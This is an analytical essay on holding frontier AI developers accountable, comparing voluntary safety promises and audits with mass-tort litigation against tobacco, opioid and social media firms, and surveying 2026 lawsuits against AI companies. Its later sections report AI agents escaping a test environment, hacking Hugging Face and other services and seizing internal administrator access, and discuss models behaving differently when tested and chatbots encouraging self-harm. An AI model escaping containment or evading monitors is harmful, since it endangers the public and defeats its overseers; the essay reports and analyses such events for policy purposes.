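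Frontier developers also depend on each other's safety, since a disaster at one company could bring strict laws for all. But in the 1980s most electricity companies had regional monopolies, so they could share safety methods with other plants without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and might have to share methods that give them an advantage. There is also no federal regulator that can shut them down.

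The head of the White House AI task force may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). If the organisation can only publish principles, it will resemble the early Responsible Care. To work like the nuclear institute, it would need inspectors with access to unreleased models and a regulator to call on when a company ignored them.

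### When a promise binds a company

A voluntary promise can become enforceable through another law or a contract. Consumer protection law may make companies liable for failing to provide safeguards they advertise, and lawsuits are starting to test this. Investors can also bring claims against companies that sell shares to the public, as Anthropic now does, for misleading them about safety. A government agency could write the accord's terms into a contract with a developer and cancel it if the developer broke them.

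State law could enforce the accord more directly. If a large developer included its accord promises in the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the state could impose a small penalty on it for breaking them. This would not require action by Congress, though the company could still remove the promises later.

A promise also has to be specific enough for outsiders to check whether the company kept it. They can easily check whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December if it names the auditor, but they would find it very hard to prove that its controls were not "robust". Enforcement may make promises vaguer, because a company that fears being sued over them has a reason to avoid specifics.

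### What the first audits would have to show

An audit could easily confirm that a company has a safety team, a policy and a committee, but that would be little evidence that its models are under control. A useful auditor would need access to the company's strongest internal models and the power to stage incidents, such as having a model try to leave its test environment to see whether the company's monitoring detects the attempt.

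The auditor would have to stage many escapes. A monitoring system that misses 1 escape in 100 would still have a 37 percent chance of catching 100 staged escapes in a row (0.99^100), so a perfect result in 100 trials would be weak evidence. After 300 trials, the chance falls to about 5 percent. The auditor would need about 3,000 trials without a miss to show with the same confidence that the system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. These figures assume that the staged escapes resemble real ones, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

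The auditor should also look at real incidents. It could compare the company's internal logs with its public statements, check how long the company took to fix each fault, and ask whether a bad test result had ever delayed a model's release. A company that has run hundreds of tests without changing any decision may have very safe models, or it may be ignoring the results.

The public would need to know what the auditor examined, what it found and what the company withheld from it. The company could black out security details, as in the Illinois audits. None of this is likely to be ready for the January board meetings. If a company hires its auditor at the end of December, the committee will probably have to rely on what managers tell it.

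## What lawsuits achieved against tobacco, opioids and social media

A company that breaks its safety promises, or never makes any, can still be sued. Lawsuits have made cigarette companies, opioid sellers and Meta pay billions of dollars and accept rules on how they do business. But the main cigarette settlement came 44 years after the first smoker sued, and Meta settled with the states only after many of the affected teenagers had grown up.

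### How a mass tort becomes regulation

A mass tort is a large group of claims over the same product or conduct. A smoker with lung cancer can seldom afford to sue a cigarette company alone, because she has to pay medical experts and may wait years for the appeals to finish. If thousands of people have similar claims, their lawyers can share the cost. Federal courts can also send similar cases from around the country to a single judge for the stages before trial, a procedure called multidistrict litigation.

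The claims then go through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. A victim who suspected that the company knew about a danger may be able to prove it with the company's own memos.

Next, the court holds a few test trials, which lawyers call bellwethers. The verdicts don't usually bind the other victims, but they help both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth. Suppose 10,000 people have similar claims, and the victims win half the test trials and receive an average of $2 million per win. Each claim is then worth about $1 million before legal costs, and the company might pay up to $10 billion to settle them all.

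State attorneys general often sue too. They may seek to recover what the state has spent on victims or to collect penalties under consumer protection law. They can also press the company to change its conduct, and if it agrees, a judge can turn the settlement into a binding court judgment. Settlements can therefore ban an industry from advertising on billboards in most of the country without a vote by any legislature.

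### Forty years of lost tobacco cases

In March 1954 Ira Lowe, a factory worker with lung cancer, sued the cigarette company R.J. Reynolds in St. Louis. His side later dropped the case. Smokers and their families filed hundreds more suits over the next four decades, and none won, according to Engstrom and Rabin's *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (2021).

The tobacco companies had decided to "refuse to settle any case for any amount", as an industry memo put it, because one payment would have encouraged thousands of other smokers to sue. They made each case as expensive as they could. Their lawyers questioned Rose Cipollone, a smoker who sued in 1983, for four days, including about whether she bit her fingernails. A jury awarded $400,000 in her case, but the companies appealed. Cipollone had died by 1992, when her family dropped the case shortly before a second trial. By then her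 lawyers had spent more than $500,000 of their own money, not counting their time.

Judges often barred lawyers from sharing the documents they had obtained, so the next smoker's lawyer had to start again. Many jurors also thought that people who chose to smoke had only themselves to blame.

The tobacco companies' position weakened in 1993, when whistleblowers began to release internal documents about nicotine and advertising to children. The following year, about 60 law firms put in $100,000 each to bring a class action, a single suit on behalf of some 90 million smokers. A federal appeals court threw it out in 1996, partly because the smokers came from states with different laws.

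Mississippi found a better approach in May 1994, when its attorney general, Mike Moore, sued tobacco companies to recover what the state had spent on treating poor people with smoking-related diseases. Because the state was suing over its own spending, the companies couldn't argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. Most other states had filed their own suits by the summer of 1997, usually with experienced private lawyers who would take a share of any money recovered.

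Discovery then badly damaged the companies. Their documents showed that they had paid for misleading research, manipulated the nicotine in cigarettes and recruited teenagers as "replacement" smokers. Minnesota's case alone uncovered about 35 million pages.

In 1997 the tobacco companies and the state attorneys general agreed on a national deal worth $368.5 billion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would have regulated nicotine, and the companies would have received broad protection from future class actions. The deal needed approval from Congress, where it stalled. The companies instead settled with the four states whose cases were closest to a verdict, for about $40 billion over 25 years. Mississippi settled less than a week before its trial, and Minnesota settled during closing arguments. These settlements gave the other 46 states a good idea of what their cases were worth, and in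 November 1998 they settled for $206 billion, also over 25 years.

### What the 1998 tobacco settlement changed

The Master Settlement Agreement banned cigarette billboards and advertising aimed at children, and limited the use of brand names to sponsor events. It closed the Tobacco Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, and made the companies pay about $1.5 billion towards a foundation that campaigns against smoking. The companies also had to put their released documents on public websites, and researchers can now search nearly 15 million of them.

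Smoking fell after the settlement, especially among young people. In surveys by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the share of high school students who had smoked in the past month dropped from 36 percent in 1997 to 22 percent in 2003. Adult smoking fell from 24 percent in 1998 to 14 percent in 2019.

The settlement probably caused part of this fall, because the leading companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed. But 38 states also raised tobacco taxes substantially between 1988 and 1998, many cities and states banned smoking indoors, and adult smoking had been declining since the 1960s. The companies also softened the settlement's effect. Viscusi and Hersch (2009), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, found that the companies spent more on marketing after the settlement, and that most of the increase went on price discounts.

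The states used little of the money against smoking. The settlement set no rules for how they spent it, although many people involved had expected them to pay for programmes that help smokers quit. Between 2000 and 2019 the states spent 2.6 percent of their income from the settlement and tobacco taxes on preventing smoking and helping people stop. New York spent $700,000 on sprinklers for a public golf course, and North Carolina gave $42 million to tobacco farmers for "modernization and marketing". Engstrom and Rabin acknowledge that the states have a partial defence. They had paid smokers' medical bills with money they could have spent on roads and parks, so they had some claim to spend the repayment on those things.

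Publishing documents from the lawsuits may have done more good than the payments. Engstrom and Rabin argue that lawsuits can draw attention to a problem, expose what a company knew and make it easier for politicians to act. The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the tobacco industry rose from 58 percent in 1980 to 75 percent in 1996. When the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, it relied heavily on documents from lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency had no power to do so, and Congress granted it that power in 2009. Engstrom and Rabin admit that they can't prove the lawsuits caused these changes, because medical evidence against smoking was growing at the same time.

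### Opioids: a rule that came early and failed

Purdue Pharma won approval for OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, in late 1995. Its salespeople told doctors it was less addictive than competing drugs. In April 1999, Jackie Burton, a 28-year-old mother of two in Ohio, died of an OxyContin overdose. Her family's lawyer sued in 2001, faced a table full of Purdue's lawyers at each hearing, and dropped the case 18 months later.

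By 2007 patients and their families had filed about 1,400 suits against Purdue, which had beaten hundreds of them, often by blaming the patient. It issued a press release headlined "65-0". In 2007 it paid $75 million to settle the claims of about 5,000 people who shared a law firm. The terms were confidential and the payment didn't make the news, so other victims learned little from it about what their claims might be worth.

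The government did better at first. In May 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty to misleading marketing and agreed to pay more than $600 million. It also paid $19.5 million to 26 states and the District of Columbia, and accepted court judgments that barred it from misrepresenting the risk of addiction and required it to watch for signs of abuse.

These rules came only eight years after Burton's death, but they didn't stop the epidemic. Sales of OxyContin rose from $1.5 billion in 2002 to almost $3 billion in 2009. The $600 million penalty may have been too small. According to the prosecutor, it equalled 90 percent of Purdue's profit on OxyContin during the offence. If so, Purdue would have made money from its crime even if it had known from the start that it would have to pay.

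The rules also applied to only one company, which supplied about 3 percent of the country's prescription opioids between 2006 and 2012. Nearly 50,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses in 2019, many from heroin or illegal fentanyl. Some patients had turned to these drugs after becoming addicted to prescribed pills.

### The larger opioid settlements

A second wave of opioid lawsuits began in 2014. More than 2,700 cities, counties, tribes and hospitals eventually had cases before one federal judge in Cleveland, and nearly every state sued in its own courts. They sued the companies that distributed and sold the pills as well as those that made them.

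In February 2022 the three largest drug distributors and Johnson & Johnson completed a settlement worth up to $26 billion. The distributors agreed to send their shipping data to an independent clearinghouse, which can spot a small-town pharmacy that buys suspicious quantities from several suppliers. Johnson & Johnson agreed to stay out of the opioid business. The states had learned from the tobacco settlement, so this agreement reserved at least 85 percent of the money for dealing with the epidemic. Later settlements with pharmacies and other manufacturers brought the total above $50 billion.

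The companies paid even though courts disagreed about whether they had broken the law. Many of the suits relied on public nuisance law, which lets a state stop conduct that harms the public, such as a quarry dumping rubble on the road. An Oklahoma judge used it in 2019 to order Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million. The Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned the award five to one on 9 November 2021, holding that public nuisance law did not extend to making and selling a lawful drug. In *Using Public Nuisance Law to “Solve” the Opioid Crisis*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Malcolm (2021) agrees with the result and argues that elected politicians should deal with the crisis. Ohio's highest court also rejected such claims in 2024, because of a state product liability law.

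Johnson & Johnson agreed to the outline of its national settlement four months before it won in Oklahoma. When the law is unclear, a company may prefer a large but known payment to thousands of trials, and a state may prefer that payment to the risk of getting nothing.

### Purdue's bankruptcy

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, which paused the lawsuits against it. Its owners, the Sackler family, had by then taken about $11 billion out of the company. They offered to pay up to $6 billion toward a settlement if the court protected them from all further opioid suits, including suits by victims who rejected the deal.

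The Supreme Court rejected Purdue's bankruptcy plan by five votes to four in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* in June 2024. It held that bankruptcy law doesn't let a court take away people's claims against someone who isn't bankrupt unless those people consent. The parties then negotiated a new plan worth about $7.4 billion, most of it from the Sacklers, and a judge approved it in November 2025. Victims who refuse the new deal can still sue the family.

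By one estimate, the claims against Purdue came to more than $40 trillion. The $7.4 billion settlement is less than 0.02 percent of that, though many of the claims would have failed at trial and the total is far above any realistic award. The case also shows how owners can take profits out of a company years before its victims reach court. *Opioid Accountability* (2023), an article in the *Tennessee Law Review*, questions whether the opioid litigation brought real accountability. It cites a newspaper editorial that welcomed the lawsuits but noted that they had come "long after victims are dead".

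### Social media and the design-defect theory

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. A teenager who sues Instagram over posts that encouraged her to starve herself will probably lose. For years the law protected social media companies from most such claims.

Lawyers have found a way around the problem by suing over the design of the apps. Late-night notifications can keep a child awake and an endless feed can keep her scrolling, regardless of what the content says or who wrote it. US District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, let some claims go ahead because they concerned the apps' design, according to Daily Journal's *Meta reaches settlement before first federal social media addiction bellwether trial*.

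Two juries found against Meta in 2026, KQED reports. In Los Angeles, a jury held Meta and Google's YouTube liable for negligent design in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had wilfully broken consumer protection law. The judge ordered the company to pay $942 million and to change how its products work for young users in the state.

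Snap and TikTok settled with the Los Angeles plaintiff before the trial, according to The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit* (2026). All four companies also settled with a Kentucky school district whose case was due to be the first federal test trial, but about 1,200 other districts still had cases. The Next Web cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the schools' lawsuits could in theory cost the companies almost $400 billion.

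### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta's largest trial began in Oakland in August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused the company of designing addictive features and hiding the dangers from the public. The states said, for instance, that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had publicly promoted a "Take a Break" feature although few teenagers used it (Michigan Public, 2026).

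On 26 August, the day after Mosseri began to testify, Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion over ten years. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) lists the main terms. Meta will limit how long children can use Instagram and Facebook each day, stop sending them notifications during school hours, check users' ages and give parents more control. An independent auditor will assess whether Meta has made these changes and whether they work. The judge approved the agreement within hours.

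Meta can easily afford to pay $1.7 billion a year, which is about three days of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The changes to its apps may cost it more if teenagers spend less time on Instagram and therefore see fewer advertisements.

Meta also said the states would receive about $5.3 billion of the total only if YouTube and TikTok adopted similar safety features and together paid the same amount. This condition gives the states a strong reason to pursue those two companies. It also protects Meta from losing teenagers to an app with no time limit, which may be why Meta accepted such strict rules.

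Meta and YouTube appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) report. If the appeals court decides that Section 230 covers design as well as content, many of the remaining claims will lose most of their value. Meta's agreement with the states should survive, because Meta consented to it.

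Meta has meanwhile become more willing to settle. On 30 October it agreed to settle during jury selection for the second Los Angeles test trial, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. *Meta settles another social media addiction case just before trial* (Bell, 2026) notes that this left Snap as the only defendant.

### How long the first rules took

The table counts the years until a lawsuit produced a rule of conduct that covered a large part of the country.

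| Industry | Early evidence of harm | First lawsuit | First broad conduct rule | Years from evidence to rule | Years from lawsuit to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1928 | 1954 | 1998 | 70 | 44 |
| OxyContin | 1999 | 2001 | 2007 | 8 | 6 |
| Opioid distribution | 1999 | 2012 | 2022 | 23 | 10 |
| Instagram | 2019 | 2022 | 2026 | 7 | 4 |

The starting dates are debatable. An American study linked heavy smoking to cancer in 1928, but most people didn't hear about the danger until the 1950s. For opioids, the table starts with Burton's death, though she was probably not the first victim. For Instagram, it starts with a 2019 slide in which Meta's researchers said the app worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. Scientists still disagree about how much harm social media does.

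The table also leaves out rules that came from legislatures. Congress required warnings on cigarette packets from 1966, 32 years before the settlement.

Lawsuits seem to be getting faster, though four examples are too few to establish a trend. Lawyers who had fought the tobacco companies later led the opioid cases, and they already knew how to pool their money and work with the states. The four examples also include only lawsuits that eventually succeeded. Cities sued gun manufacturers around the time of the tobacco settlement, and in 2005 Congress responded with a law that protects the industry from most such claims. AI developers could ask Congress for similar protection if they started to lose.

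### Should lawsuits make the rules?

W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who studies risk, is a leading critic of regulation through litigation. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Viscusi (1998) recounts that cigarette companies and government officials, chiefly state attorneys general, together wrote the federal law proposed in 1997. When Congress didn't pass it, they put a smaller version into a private settlement.

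Viscusi and Hersch calculate that the payments in that settlement worked mostly like a tax on cigarettes. The settlement avoided the vote that a tax normally needs and the usual process for making regulations. The companies could pass the cost on to their customers, so many of the people who paid were addicted smokers whom the industry had deceived. Viscusi and Hersch also worried that the deal would reduce competition, but they found no clear sign that the largest companies had gained market share.

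Luff (2015) takes the opposite view in *Regulating Tobacco Through Litigation*, arguing that courts have been better than other institutions at producing technical information about tobacco and can avoid the obstacles that stop those institutions from regulating it. History partly supports him. Congress failed to approve stronger rules in 1998, and the public learned what the tobacco companies knew largely because judges made them hand over their files.

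Viscusi's objection would apply with some force to AI. A few attorneys general and the largest developers could agree on safety rules that suited both sides, without giving start-ups or the public a say. A judge can review whether a settlement is fair, but has much less time and technical help than a regulator. But a settlement that required developers to publish their test results would make it easier for Congress to write a good law later.

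### What could work against AI developers

Discovery is probably the most useful part of litigation for AI. A frontier developer keeps test results, incident logs and messages from its safety staff, and a lawsuit could show whether managers had read a warning before they released a model. Plaintiffs could easily compare the developer's public claims with these records, as the states did with "Take a Break".

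The public benefits only if the documents are published, though. When Kentucky settled with Purdue in 2015, its attorney general had to "completely destroy" the company documents the state held. States that sue AI developers could insist on a public archive like the one for tobacco. The archive would have to leave out details that could help an attacker.

State governments would also be strong plaintiffs. A man who lost money after letting an AI agent trade with his savings might look foolish to a jury, as smokers did. A state that had paid to restore its hospitals' computers after an AI-assisted attack would get more sympathy, and it could afford to hire experts.

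A settlement could also make voluntary promises binding. If the promises in the 2026 accord were part of a court judgment, a judge could punish a company that ignored them, and a new president couldn't cancel them. Meta's agreement already includes an independent auditor. Its condition about YouTube and TikTok might also be useful, since AI developers often say they can't slow down unless their competitors do.

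### Why rare disasters are different

Cigarettes still kill about 480,000 Americans a year, and the scale of the harm helped the lawyers who sued tobacco companies. Researchers could compare smokers with non-smokers to show how much cancer cigarettes caused, and states could add up the cost of treating smokers. If one case failed, other victims could sue.

None of this would be possible for a kind of AI disaster that had never happened. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic. In most decades there would be no victims, so nobody could sue for damages, obtain the developer's documents or hold a test trial. A near miss usually gives no one a claim for compensation.

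If the epidemic then happened, the developer probably couldn't pay for it. Even Purdue's victims will receive only a small part of what they claimed, although its owners had years of profits to contribute. A settlement could make the company behave better afterwards, but if the epidemic had been bad enough, there would be no second one to prevent.

Mass torts therefore suit AI harms that are common and fairly small, such as chatbots encouraging vulnerable teenagers to hurt themselves. Several of the first suits against AI developers are of this kind. Mass torts could also reduce the risk of a catastrophe if they exposed careless testing or led to a settlement that required better security throughout the company. But they would do this only by luck, because lawyers would choose cases based on injuries that had already occurred.

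### The law's pace and AI's pace

Cigarettes changed little between 1954 and 1998, so rules based on old evidence still fitted the product. AI models change much faster. METR, an organisation that tests them, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that models complete successfully half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that this task length, measured mostly on software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours for the best public models.

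The states' case against Meta took 34 months, from October 2023 to August 2026, which is quick for a mass tort. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks AI models can do would become about 700 times as long in that time (2^(34/3.6)). If a similar case began today, when a model can do 27 hours of work, models could do about nine years of full-time work by the time it ended.

Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and a model that can work for longer isn't necessarily more dangerous. Courts can also move faster in an emergency, but a state would need evidence of the danger, and the company holds most of that evidence.

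A settlement that covered only the model that caused the harm would probably be out of date before the judge approved it. The states could instead ask for duties that apply to each new model, such as testing by outsiders before the company uses the model internally. They could also ask for a court-appointed monitor who can make the tests harder as models improve. The developer might accept these terms to avoid a trial, as Meta accepted its auditor, but the states would first need a case strong enough to take to trial.

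## What courts are doing about AI harm now

By the end of November 2026, at least ten states and many families and former users of ChatGPT had sued OpenAI. Most of the suits concern people who came to harm, or harmed others, after long conversations with a chatbot. A few concern AI agents that escaped their developer's control. In those cases, states and campaign groups want judges to make companies change how they train and test models before something worse happens.

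### Is a chatbot a product?

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies. She also sued its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of reliable age checks, but not for claims about the ideas that the chatbots expressed.

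The distinction comes from older cases about books. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by two mushroom hunters who had needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it accepted that an aviation chart can be a product, because pilots use it as a tool, and suggested that faulty software might be one too. A chatbot resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart.

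Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. A company that wins this argument can defeat many claims early, because courts seldom award damages for protected speech. Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. This left the First Amendment question open for later in the case.

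In January 2026, before Conway had to answer that question, the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. No appeals court reviewed Conway's early ruling, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. The suits may have contributed to Character.AI's decision in November 2025 to stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, though Congress and regulators were also pressing the company.

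### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI later planned to auction its platform on 1 December 2026, along with the private chats from more than 21 million American accounts. More than 2.1 million of those accounts are registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). A bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general objected that the plan had no safeguards for the people whose chats were for sale.

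A company's promise to protect children may do little after it sells the product, unless the buyer adopts the promise too. States have had some success in getting buyers to make such commitments. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, more than two dozen states sued to stop it from selling customers' data without their consent. The buyer promised to honour the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. Similar terms would help Character.AI's users more than damages would, because damages can't make a leaked conversation private again.

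### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They say OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says Adam broke its rules and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help.

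Because OpenAI's software flagged the messages as dangerous, the Raines can ask why the company didn't then end the conversations or have a person look at them. Most victims of an AI accident would struggle to name a precaution the company could have taken.

Parents clearly have standing, the legal right to bring a suit, when a child dies. Causation is harder to prove because a suicide usually has several causes, and courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own act, which can mean that a defendant's carelessness didn't legally cause the death. OpenAI could also dispute that it had a duty to prevent the death. In 1988 the California Supreme Court ruled that a church whose pastors had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. The Raines can answer that the pastors hadn't designed and sold a product. Judges and juries often decide whether a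 product is safe enough, so their competence is less of a problem here than in the suits over escaped agents.

Other plaintiffs have made similar claims. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reported that lawyers for seven of them accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that Tech Justice Law, a legal group that helped bring the Raines' case, filed four more suits in October 2026, on top of a dozen earlier ones. California courts have combined many of the group's suits into a single coordinated proceeding, the state's version of multidistrict litigation, so test trials may follow.

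These plaintiffs usually bring several claims in case one fails. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes strict product liability, negligence, unfair competition and "negligent undertaking". Negligent undertaking applies to someone who takes on a protective task and does it carelessly, such as a pool owner who hires a lifeguard but lets him sleep on duty. This claim could turn a company's voluntary safety features into legal duties, though it might also make companies wary of adding them.

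The free speech question that Conway left open has come up again in a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, and that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her case is harder than the Raines' in one way, because another person committed a crime between the conversation and the death. If she wins, developers will have to think much more about misuse.

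### The July 2026 escape

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models with advanced hacking abilities. AI agents running on these models got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. It announced the incident on 21 July and called it "unprecedented" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

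According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), investigators then found that OpenAI's agents had also attacked the RubyGems coding service and gotten into a portal for Australian health statistics. California alleges that a swarm of agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

Hugging Face could sue for the cost of repairing its systems, but that cost would be tiny compared with the damage escaped agents might do to a power grid. The main lawsuits have therefore come from states and campaign groups, which are asking for limits on how companies develop AI.

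| Plaintiff | Date | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Suit in June, motion on 28 September | No new OpenAI models without independent safety guardrails |
| Eight states | 14 October | No self-improving OpenAI models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values |
| Four nonprofits | 12 November | No more capable models from five developers |
| California | 16 November | Changes to OpenAI's business practices |

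### Florida and the eight states

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its ten claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance, and it wants to hold Altman personally liable, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The suit was originally about harm to ChatGPT users, especially children. It moved to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

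Later that month Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. He cited the escapes and argued in his motion that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" by calling for limits on their own industry.

OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The motion may have contributed to the pause, but OpenAI already had its own reasons to be worried. The pause could weaken Florida's case, because a judge may see no urgent need to halt training that has already stopped. But OpenAI decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume, and an injunction would take that decision away from the company.

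The eight states that sued in October were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading parents and other customers about ChatGPT's safety, and they want civil penalties and changes to the chatbot, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

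The states' proposed limit on self-improving models would be hard to enforce. An injunction has to be clear enough for the company to know how to obey it, and researchers have no accepted test for whether a model is aligned with human values. Florida's demand for independent guardrails is easier to turn into an order the company can follow, because a judge could name an outside tester and list what it must check.

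### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has made two claims. The first is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a broad state law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that it instead removed safeguards from those models and, weeks before the July attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

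Bonta's other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. He says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) says the Guardian's account of the suit doesn't explain what the incidents were, so some may have been minor. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. A judge can now order the company to hand over the rest and punish it if it refuses.

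OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published a technical report and a separate independent report, told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Being singled out is a weak legal defence, since a speeding driver can't escape a fine by pointing to other speeding drivers. It is a better argument about the remedy, because an order that binds only OpenAI would leave its rivals free to take the same risks.

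#### What the state could win

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from them and repay people who lost money. He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If each of 80 escapes counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a small sum for OpenAI. But a court could count misleading statements instead. In a case over pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million.

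The complaint's title page cites the UCL and the state's public nuisance law but not SB 53, and news accounts describe only those two claims. Bonta could still use SB 53 within his UCL claim, because the UCL lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. He alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which would resemble a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework.

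He has good reasons not to depend on SB 53. It lets him seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, while under nuisance law he can seek a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models. SB 53 also requires companies to report a loss of control mainly when someone dies or is injured, and nobody seems to have been physically hurt in July.

#### The legal obstacles

Bonta has standing because state law authorises the attorney general to bring both claims. Causation is simpler than in the chatbot cases because the agents were OpenAI's own and no customer or criminal directed them.

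The deception claim may be his strongest. OpenAI could argue that its posts about safety research are public debate protected by the First Amendment, not advertising. But in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a case about Nike's defense of working conditions in its suppliers' factories, the California Supreme Court held that a company's factual statements about its own operations can count as commercial speech even when they are part of a public debate. The First Amendment does not protect commercial speech that is misleading.

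Winning on deception might not make anyone safer, though, because OpenAI could comply by promising less without changing how it tests its models. To change the testing, Bonta probably needs to win on nuisance or persuade the judge that the testing is an unfair practice.

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference that affects a considerable number of people. A break-in at one company does not obviously qualify, so Bonta will have to show that the escapes are part of a continuing danger to the public. If OpenAI has fixed the faults that let the agents out, it will say the danger is over. The judge will also have to decide what duty of care a developer has when it tests a model that nobody outside the company can use.

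State courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends, as the opioid cases showed. California's courts have read it fairly broadly. In 2017 a state appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The case is a helpful precedent for Bonta because the companies had to pay for removing old paint to protect children who had not yet been poisoned. But doctors had measured the harm from lead for decades, and the case took 19 years from the first complaint to a $305 million settlement.

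How well a judge could rule depends on what Bonta asks for. She can't easily decide how capable a model should be allowed to become, but she could more easily order OpenAI to keep dangerous experiments on computers with no internet connection, report each escape within a day and pay for an independent monitor.

### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

Four days before Bonta filed his suit, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, represents them. The groups want the court to go much further and stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits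 on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

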